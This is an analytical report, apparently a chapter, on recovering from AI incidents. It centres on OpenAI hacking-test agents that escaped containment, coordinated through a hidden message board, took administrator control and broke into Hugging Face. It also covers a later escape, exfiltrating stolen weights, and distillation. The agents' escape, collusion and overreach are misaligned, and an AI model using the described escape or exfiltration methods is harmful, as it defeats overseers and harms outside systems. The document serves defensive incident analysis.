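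The tests measured how well models can hack, so OpenAI ran them without the safeguards on its customers' models. A research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, played a smaller part. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. A curve of OpenAI's working capacity would have barely dipped, even though the company had lost the ability to test dangerous models safely.

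### OpenAI's response by date

The right-hand column shows which of Bartlet and Savage's seven parts of recoverability each step tested. Escape and evacuation doesn't appear because nobody was in physical danger. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Part tested |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Situational awareness, management |
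| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have administrator control of a shared package service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials | Containment |
| 6 July | A rebuilt package service comes online at 01:16 | Recovery |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Management |
| 8 July | Agents regain outside access at 00:06, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuild | Containment |
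| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't notice | Situational awareness |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | Situational awareness, containment |
| 20 July | Responders clear out the agents' accounts, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face | Prosecution, external assistance |
| 23 July | By this date OpenAI has shut down the research model's family and locked its weights | Containment |
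| 25 July | OpenAI halts derivative models | Containment |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down a checkpoint it had overlooked | Situational awareness |

The alert of 27 June was the best chance to end the incident early. The responders had already worked out that agents were leaving each other messages in the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. In the on-call staff's defence, a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so many of its alarms will be false. But no customer was waiting for the results, so a pause would have done little harm. Suppose that an hour with agents loose on the network would do 20 times as much harm as an hour of lost testing. Under the rule for weighing false alarms, the staff should then have stopped the run unless they were about 95 per cent sure that it was harmless.

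Information within OpenAI also failed to reach the people who needed it. Around 26 May, one internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The responders of 27 June also knew about the messages. Yet when OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. On a warship, both groups would have reported what they knew to damage control central.

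The delay on 19 July caused measurable harm. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They took over an underlying server about an hour later, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. Responders didn't delete that account until 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began stopping the tests.

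The clean-up was thorough once it started. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked the hacking test and cut off outside network access for this kind of research. It eventually removed the package service from the environment.

The models took longer to deal with than the servers. OpenAI shut down the research model's family four days after the alert, but it overlooked one checkpoint, which handled little traffic and stayed available for another six days. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find in their original locations and began changing their encryption keys.

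Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the start of the break-in. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of its own alert, so most of the delay came from its failure to notice sooner. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI even contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

### What Hugging Face did

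Hugging Face had less warning and was responding to an attacker it couldn't identify. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of those alerts exposed the break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had by then closed the entry points, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised servers. It had also replaced the credentials it knew were affected and begun replacing others as a precaution.

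That covers containment, prosecution and recovery. Replacing credentials was a good precaution, because OpenAI's later timeline shows that agents had collected credentials for databases, private code, internal messaging and the company's private network. OpenAI's findings also give some outside confirmation that the replacements worked. When its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

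Hugging Face also checked that its published software packages were clean, and it found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. This was probably its most important check, because customers download those files and run them elsewhere. Rebuilding the company's own servers would not help a customer who had already downloaded a tampered file.

The speed of the response is harder to establish. The intrusion spread through several clusters over a weekend. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calculates that the agents went from one server to administrator-level access across clusters in under 13 hours. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, but the company's disclosure gives no clock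 times. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weak.

Responders had to review more than 17,000 logged events to find out what the intruder had done. At one minute per event, one analyst would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. Hugging Face gave the job to AI agents, which finished in hours. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

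The first models Hugging Face tried for this refused, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the commercial providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from passing to another company.

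Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. Arranging access with a commercial provider in advance would also help. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, but only after the attack. Even a company with such access would be wise to keep a model of its own, because commercial models can become unavailable. Fable 5 had been switched off for everyone until 1 July, less than two weeks before the break-in.

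External assistance also went from the victim to the source of the damage, which navies wouldn't expect. Hugging Face published its disclosure without knowing who had attacked it. Four days later, it confirmed to OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. That helped OpenAI connect its internal alert of 19 July with the attack. If Hugging Face had waited to publish until its investigation was complete, OpenAI might have treated the alert as a purely internal problem for longer.

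### Whether the fire reignited

OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had the rebuilt package service online five hours 26 minutes later. That is an excellent restoration time, but the restoration failed after two days if a fault that returns within 30 days counts as the same incident.

The escape after the rebuild only partly resembles a fire reigniting from its own embers. The flaw that agents had used to become administrators in June stayed closed, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed. Agents got out through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

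The rebuild fixed one fault, but it didn't remove the reason agents kept looking for flaws. The resumed tests used the same research model, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The research model had also been trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of a task.

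The events of 19 July were closer to a reflash. Agents running a different research model found key material and software that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. A search on 6 July probably wouldn't have found these leftovers, because the earlier agents didn't steal the service's signing key until 13 July, but a continuing search might have found them.

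### The test that OpenAI needed before restarting

Trying the old route again would not have been enough, because it was closed. Three failures are also weak evidence about whether that route worked. If the attempts were independent, the true chance of success could still have been as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

A better test would have let agents look for a new way out. OpenAI could have put a copy of the rebuilt service behind a second, separately built barrier with no internet connection, and placed a harmless marker server between the two barriers. It could then have run the same research model on the hardest tasks, with as much time as in the real tests. If any agent had reached the marker or left a message for another agent, OpenAI would have had to delay the restart.

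The trial would have needed to be large. Agents regained outside access no more than about a day after the hacking tests resumed. If agents at that scale take a day on average to find such a flaw, a three-day trial has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. With a tenth as many agents, the trial would need 30 days for the same chance. These figures are rough because one escape is a poor basis for an average, but they suggest that a short trial with a few agents would probably have missed the flaw.

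A good watch could have protected Hugging Face even if the trial had missed the flaw. The agents first connected to an outside site, a public bug-tracking page, about 76 hours before information first leaked from Hugging Face's servers. An alarm for any connection from the test environment to an unapproved address would have given responders three days to act.

Jake Williams, another specialist quoted by IANS, similarly argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package service but didn't add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI had responded to the problem by removing the agents' shared credential, blocking the flaws it knew about and restricting what agents could ask the service to do. These measures made another escape less likely but wouldn't have detected one.

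### OpenAI's promised changes

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a similar halt in some of Anthropic's training environments while the company added real-time monitoring.

Three of the changes in OpenAI's August plan bear directly on recovery:

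| Promised change | What it might have altered | What the plan left open |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers, which set the response to each kind of worrying behaviour | The message board would have gone to senior responders by 27 June | OpenAI was still writing the triggers, and a new kind of behaviour may not fit any of them |
| Decision rights, including who approves restoration | Someone would have had to take responsibility for the restart of 7 July | The conditions that person must check before approving |
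| Automatic stops when on-call staff don't respond, and tools that halt a whole class of tests | Responders could have ended every hacking test at once on 19 July | Whether the stops would work, since OpenAI was still building them |

Under the plan, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff paged about a severe alert are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

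The rule can cover only the worst alerts. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside experts were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, according to a summary by Krylova (2026) in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. If there were 20,000 incidents and each took one person half an hour to review, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one employee's time. So the severity triggers matter more than the time limit, because they determine which alerts get a quick human decision.

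OpenAI says its new monitoring, which covers the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what this incident looked like, so detecting it in old records is easier than detecting a new attack would be.

The company also found that agents became over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. Strong barriers are still needed, because a test of how well a model can hack has to leave some of its restraints off, or it will underestimate what the model could do for an attacker.

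### The September escape

A new escape tested the plan within four weeks. On 20 September, a research model in an environment that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. After the first successful reply, it sent 18 more, according to Zinner's *What Would It Take to Restart?* (2026). The incident tested the alarm and the automatic stop while doing little harm.

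TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. This was faster than in July, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop, but still far outside OpenAI's own half-hour limit.

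It isn't clear why the person who acknowledged the alert didn't stop the run sooner. People may relax when they think a machine has already acted. OpenAI could guard against this by treating a stop as complete only when a separate system confirms that the agents are inactive, and by paging a second person if they aren't. It could also test the automatic stop every week by starting a harmless run designed to trigger it and timing how long the run takes to stop.

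OpenAI then halted training of its latest models, announcing the pause on the same weekend as news that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted it as the company's second halt in three months. According to TechSpot, the pause also covered evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped, whereas in July it had put the same model back into use within two days.

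OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training, about four weeks after the pause began. Models no longer have internet access during this training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, which is close to the test it needed in July. Those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Engineers could then close each hole before a model in training found it. But the test can only reveal weaknesses that the attacking models are able to find, and OpenAI trains new models to surpass its current ones, so it will need to repeat the test as its models improve.

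### Who should approve a restart

Zinner asks whether a company that has lost control of a model should be the only one to decide when it is safe to try again. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. The committee is separate from management but part of the same organisation.

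There is a good argument for leaving the restart decision with the company, because its engineers understand the systems best and an outside body could take weeks to catch up. The return of Fable 5 also showed that a government can control a restart without making its conditions clear. As a reasonable compromise, the company could publish its conditions in advance and an outside auditor could confirm that it has met them. In July, for example, the conditions could have included a successful test of the emergency stop and a trial in which no agent escaped. The auditor wouldn't need to judge whether the research was worth doing.

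Outsiders have so far had little chance to check the recovery. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident, and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. The reviewers identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which later took part in the attack. But the review covered only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The decision of 27 June, the rebuild and the delay of 19 July all fall outside those dates, so the review is good evidence of how the agents behaved but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI responded.

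Jessica Hebenstreit, also quoted by IANS, complains that OpenAI tells other defenders to learn from the incident without explaining what they should do. She thinks OpenAI should have set up and paid for a public working group. This is a fair criticism of a report that describes OpenAI's own controls at length. But the report's timeline of failures is probably more useful to other companies than general advice would have been.

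The plan is weakest on notification. It assigns responsibility for telling affected parties "where appropriate" but sets no deadline, and the law may not set one either. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* argues that the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the laws of California, Illinois and New York, which would make OpenAI's disclosures voluntary.

Other cases suggest this gap matters. In early September, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on one dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. TechSpot reports that an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian health-statistics portal in June,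 but that the authorities heard about it only in September. A useful framework would set a deadline for notifying the owner of any system an agent has entered, perhaps 24 hours from the first credible evidence, because the owner may have credentials to replace and can't start until someone tells them.

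## What can be done once model weights have been copied

Shutting a model down or rolling it back works only on servers the developer controls. A model's weights are an ordinary file, and a program can run them without contacting the developer. If someone copies the file to a computer outside the developer's control, the copy will keep working as before even if the developer deletes its own weights, replaces its classifiers or restores an earlier checkpoint.

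If the weights are still being copied, the developer can stop the copying by cutting the connection. Deleting the original would also stop it, but the developer would lose its model. O'Brien and colleagues' first recommendation is that developers keep control of access to the model. They also recommend taking care over partners who hold the weights themselves.

Once the copying is over, the developer's options depend on what the other party has.

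| Case | What the developer can revoke | How it can trace the copy | What slows misuse | Whom it can pursue in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, taken without the key | The key, by destroying every copy of it | Network logs | The file is useless without the key | The intruder |
| Usable weights, stolen | Nothing in the copy itself | Watermarks, or comparing weights if the thief publishes them | Takedowns; the cost of the computers needed to run it | The thief, if a court can reach them |
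| Weights published on purpose | Future updates and support | Hosts' download records, at best | Removal from the main hosts | People who break the licence or use the model for crime |
| Abilities copied by training on the model's answers | The copier's accounts | Patterns in requests, payments and addresses | Usage limits, identity checks, altered answers | The copier, mainly for breach of contract |

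### Encrypted weights and the capture of USS Pueblo

Copied weights are more like captured equipment than a flooded compartment, because a crew can pump the water out of a compartment. Bartlet and Savage had the risk of capture in mind when they suggested scuttling a crippled uncrewed ship.

The US Navy faced this problem on 23 January 1968, when North Korean forces seized the intelligence ship USS Pueblo off Wonsan. They killed one sailor and held the other 82 men for eleven months. During the attack, the crew burned documents and smashed cipher machines with hammers, but they lacked the time and equipment to destroy everything, and North Korea captured machines and secret papers.

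Designers of cipher machines expect an enemy to capture one eventually. The machine scrambles each message according to a key, a setting that the sender and receiver share and change regularly. An enemy who has the machine but not the current key shouldn't be able to read new messages, so the United States could limit the loss by changing its keys. But experts could still study the machines for weaknesses, and any captured keys could decrypt older messages that someone had recorded.

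The key changes also failed because John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was separately selling keys to the Soviet Union. He had begun in late 1967, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. The Soviet Union probably got to examine Pueblo's machines, and Walker could have supplied the keys for them.

Encrypted model weights resemble the captured machine. Modern encryption commonly uses a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a thief has no realistic chance of guessing it. Changing the key helps a developer less than it helped the Navy, whose new keys protected messages it hadn't sent yet. If a developer encrypts its weights again with a new key, it protects only the copies it still has, because the old key still decrypts the stolen file. OpenAI began changing its keys after the July 2026 incident, which was a sensible precaution against later thefts. If someone had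 already taken an encrypted file, OpenAI would also have had to destroy every copy of the old key so that an insider like Walker couldn't sell it to the thief years later.

Usable weights work without a key, so once someone has copied them, the developer can't change anything to make the copy stop working. The file contains the model's whole value, whereas a cipher machine is valuable only while it can decrypt new messages.

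Encryption also protects the weights only partly, because a server must decrypt them to run the model. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in most of the server's memory and accept the key only if the server is running approved software. These chips make theft harder, but a flaw in the chip or the approved software could still expose the weights.

Such hardware also allows something like scuttling, which would be most useful when the weights are in another company's data centre or another country. The server could keep the key in a component that erases it when someone opens the case. The developer could also require the server to renew its permission every day, so that a seized server can't load the model again after a restart. But a fault in the renewal service would stop legitimate servers too, so the developer should let servers go without renewal for at least as long as it takes to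 repair the service.

### The LLaMA leak and two later cases

The best-known leak of usable weights is that of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another. No central server holds the file, so nobody can take it down for everyone. People soon also put the model on ordinary sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where Meta could at least ask for its removal.

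On 20 March 2023, Meta asked GitHub to remove a tool for downloading LLaMA (Meta, 2023). Other users had copied the project so often that GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 projects, including the original. This removed a convenient way of getting the weights, but they were still available on BitTorrent.

Takedowns are a weak remedy because the harm isn't proportional to the number of copies. If 1,000 people have the weights and the developer gets 99 per cent of the copies deleted, ten remain, and any one of them can be copied again for everyone else. Takedowns still have some value because many people won't search for a file that has disappeared from the usual sites, but they do much less against a criminal group or a government.

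That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive that models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" once released (U.S. Senate, 2023). They reported that when asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and withdrew soon after release because it gave wrong and troubling answers. Withdrawing Alpaca had no effect on anyone else's copy of LLaMA.

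The senators had found little serious harm by then, but they were writing only three months after the leak. LLaMA was also far weaker than today's models, so its history is poor evidence of how much damage a stolen model could do, though it is good evidence of how quickly weights spread.

In January 2024, an old model from the French company Mistral was leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The copy had a watermark, a hidden mark showing where it came from. If a developer gives each customer a differently marked copy, it can tell which one leaked. This discourages customers from sharing the weights and helps in a court case, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model. A thief who knows about the mark may also be able to remove it by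 training the model further.

The latest case shows how long a company can remain unsure what an intruder has taken. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It began telling customers the next day, and at that point had found no sign of unauthorised access to their models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 9 November, 34 days after the discovery, Fireworks said the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

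"Incomplete" could mean that the files lacked some of the weights, in which case the models may not run, or that the models were still in training, in which case they may work fairly well.

Fireworks had a second breach on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted some of its machines. Notion, which makes workplace software, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted all the data it had there, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). This protected Notion's customers from any third breach at Fireworks, but it couldn't affect anything the hackers had already copied.

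### How long a copy takes

Because a finished copy is permanent, the time it takes to make one is the developer's last chance to recover. The basic calculation is simple:

**time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted outbound rate**

At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 28 hours. OpenAI would have needed far longer in July, when more than 11 days passed between agents regaining outside access and the alert that led to their discovery. For the copy to take 11 days, the limit would have to be about 1 megabyte a second.

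These figures assume that the thief copies the file unchanged over a single connection. A thief could first quantise the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, often with only a small loss of quality. The leaked Mistral model was quantised, and in most early tests it did at least as well as the company's strongest open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

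The thief could also use several connections at once. The table shows how low the limit must be for responders to cut the connection before a one-terabyte model is fully copied.

| Time until responders cut the connection | Limit for one connection, no compression | Limit for each of three connections, with the file a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 278 megabytes a second | 23 megabytes a second |
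| 1 day | 12 megabytes a second | 1 megabyte a second |
| 11 days | 1 megabyte a second | 0.09 megabytes a second |

Detecting a theft sooner protects the weights as much as slowing the connection by the same factor. A developer that cuts its detection time from 11 days to one can allow 11 times the traffic with the same protection, and its engineers will probably prefer that to a slower connection.

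A strict limit on outgoing data can be practical because text takes up little space. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends only 40 kilobytes a second. But 1,000 such servers together send 40 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte takes about seven hours. The limit therefore has to cover the total leaving all the servers that hold the weights, and a large service can't set that total at 1 megabyte a second without cutting off customers. The service also needs to check that the traffic consists of answers. If a thief could disguise weights as answers in 1 per cent of the 40 megabytes sent each second, copying a terabyte would take about 29 days.

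Developers also have to move weights for legitimate reasons, such as sending a new version to another data centre. At 1 megabyte a second this would take more than 11 days, so engineers need a faster route for approved transfers. A thief will look for that route first, so it should stay closed unless two people have approved a specific transfer and its destination.

The calculation ignores other ways the weights could leave. An employee might carry them away on a drive or take them from a backup store, and a partner with its own copy might have no limit. An intruder who controls the equipment that enforces the limit can remove the limit, so this equipment shouldn't accept commands from the servers it monitors.

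Records of outbound network traffic also help after a break-in. If reliable records show that only 50 gigabytes left the network while the intruder was inside, the intruder can't have sent out a whole one-terabyte model, even compressed to a quarter of its size. Fireworks' customers might have waited less than five weeks for an answer if such records had existed for each of their models. If the records are missing, the safest assumption is that the intruder has the weights.

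### Copying a model through its answers

Limits on outbound data do not stop distillation, in which a customer trains its own model on the original model's answers. Two billion tokens of answers take up about 8 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model, and they leave the developer's network as normal traffic to a customer's account.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* identifies them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. For instance, they accuse Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5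 and Claude Opus. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory lists 18 American models that Moonshot used, including Fable 5.

According to the agencies, the companies hid the requests by spreading them over many accounts and sending some through cloud providers and resellers that remove information about the original customer. Others went through grey-market relay services that get around bans on particular countries. When a provider blocked one route, the requests switched automatically to another. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given. Providers often hide that reasoning, partly because it is useful training material.

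A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to Bloomberg, The Next Web's source. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory is unusually specific about models and dates, which makes it more credible, but part of the evidence presumably comes from American companies that compete with the accused. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

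Distillation leaves the developer in a better position than theft does. The copier gets only the abilities that show up in the answers it collects, has to pay for its own training, and must collect new answers when the developer releases a better model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that abilities built this way may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation. That is plausible for future models, but banning the copier's accounts doesn't remove what its current model has already learned.

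Usage limits don't help much against someone copying a model through many accounts. If a provider allows each account a million tokens a day, 2,000 accounts can collect two billion. If the provider halves the limit, the copier can open another 2,000 accounts or wait one more day, while every honest heavy user loses half their allowance. Checking who the customers are should work better, though resellers make it difficult.

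The agencies also suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. This could spoil the copiers' training data, and a copier who doesn't know about it won't switch accounts. The Next Web objects that honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of finding out. There could be many of them. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector flags all of those and also one honest account in 1,000. About 10,000 honest customers would then get altered answers, ten for every copier. Some might be using the answers to write medical software. Asking a suspicious account for identification seems better, since an honest customer can provide it or complain.

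A distilled model is also harder to trace than stolen weights. Comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation, so a developer has to rely mostly on its account records. The law is less helpful too. Axios notes that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But a distiller may never have broken into anything. CyberScoop points out that companies often distil models for legitimate purposes, and that the American developers themselves face lawsuits over the material they trained on.

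### When the developer publishes the weights

Some companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, publish their models' weights, so an ability copied from a closed American model could end up in a file anyone can download.

Publishing weights has benefits, including for recovery. Hugging Face relied on a published model to investigate its break-in. The two senators who criticised Meta accepted that open access lets more people find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Customers who hold the weights can't lose the model because of a government order or a supplier's bankruptcy, as users of Fable 5 did for 19 days.

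The same independence means that a developer can't repair other people's copies of a published model. It can publish a corrected version, warn users and ask the main hosts to delete the faulty one. Careful users will switch, but those who want the fault, perhaps because it makes the model easier to misuse, will keep the old version. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names both problems in its title. Nearly all of the developer's safety work therefore has to come before release.

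Moonshot tried one such measure with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above the previous model's 33 per cent.

Even after the removal, the new model is much more useful to an attacker than the previous one. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. If a break-in required five such tasks in a row, and the results were independent, the chance of completing all five would fall from 61 to 35 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for the previous model. An attacker can also try again when a task fails.

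The removal's limited effect isn't surprising, since much of hacking is reading and writing code, and Moonshot presumably wanted to keep those skills. Removing material may work better for subjects that depend more on particular facts, such as how to make a certain virus more dangerous. It is also likely to last longer than training a model to refuse, which someone with the weights may be able to undo with a little more training. If the model never had the knowledge, determined attackers can still find the material and either train the model on it or give it to the model to read.

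Moonshot also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service first, starting on 23 October. It published the weights on 4 November, the date Sebastian Raschka gives in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). During those 12 days the company could still have changed the model or withheld the weights. That might be long enough to find a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5, which appeared within days, but the more worrying faults could take months to surface, so a longer trial would catch more of them.

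Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should also test the version that attackers will use. Its testers could train a copy to stop refusing harmful requests, connect it to good hacking tools and measure what it can do. If the result is above a limit that the developer set beforehand, it can withhold the weights and offer the model only as a service. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered doing this with LLaMA by giving researchers access through its own servers.

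### Is recovery planning beside the point?

The argument against recovery planning is strongest for the most capable models. If a hostile government or a criminal group steals the weights of a model that can break into power grids or help to design a weapon, the harm could be greater than that of all the developer's past outages combined. No recovery plan can reverse it. The thieves can take years to improve the model, remove its safeguards and wait for cheaper computers to run it. Restoring the developer's service in four hours instead of forty does not help the victims. In the yearly-loss formula, the irrecoverable part is so large that the rest hardly matters. Every engineer who rehearses a restoration could instead be working to prevent theft of the weights. A good record of quick restorations might even mislead the public, because it shows only that the company can repair minor damage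 quickly.

People who favour recovery planning can point to the bypass of Fable 5, OpenAI's July break-in and its September escape. In each case the developer still controlled its weights and had to stop something, repair it and start again. Criminals also often want access rather than the model itself. In what Google's researchers call "LLMJacking", they steal a company's credentials for an AI service and resell the access. Greig reports that this has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million before someone revoked the credentials. A victim that revokes them on the first day avoids most of that loss. Incidents like these are common enough that a developer without a recovery plan would cause a lot of avoidable harm.

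Counting incidents this way leaves out those that nobody notices. A thief who copies weights quietly and uses them in private may never appear in the record, while an outage always does. The proportion of incidents after which only the developer has the weights is therefore probably lower than it looks.

I think the first position is right about restoration but wrong about most of the work that comes before it. A theft usually begins as an ordinary break-in, with a stolen credential or a compromised server, and becomes irreversible only when enough of the file has left. Monitoring, separate credentials and the authority to cut a connection at night serve both purposes. A developer that has to choose should pay for stopping unusual transfers sooner before it pays for loading a restored model faster. It still needs a recovery plan after a theft, since the intruder may remain in its systems,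 and the next model may be there too.

### Preparing for misuse

If the weights are copied, most of the remaining work is outside the developer's control. For example, nobody could stop LLaMA from writing the scam letter in the senators' comparison, but a bank could delay a large first payment to a new account, and a parent could phone the son. Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer and order, whichever model helped to write the order. These defences work equally well against stolen weights, published weights and unknown models.

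The developer still has the model, which is an advantage. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could run its own copy on the most widely used software and report the flaws to the makers before the thief can exploit them. It might also give vetted defenders free use of the model, as Anthropic did for selected partners with Mythos 5. The developer will often have more computing power than the thief, at least for a while.

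Slowing a thief down is useful even if nobody can stop them, because it gives software makers time to fix flaws the stolen model could find. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and each week software makers fix a tenth of those that remain. After 12 weeks, about 280 are left. If they fix a fifth each week, about 70 are left. A takedown or a lack of computing power that delays the thief for three months therefore helps much more when the makers work fast, and hardly at all if they don't know they need to.

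Hospitals and software makers may well not know that a model's weights have been stolen. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and a company might prefer to say nothing while it investigates. A better rule would require the developer to issue a warning as soon as it has good evidence that usable weights have been stolen, even if nobody has been hurt. The warning should name the model, describe what it can do without its safeguards, and list the defences the developer thinks are most urgent. Other thieves would also learn that a copy exists, but they would have trouble getting it unless someone published it, while hospitals and software makers could start strengthening their defences that day.
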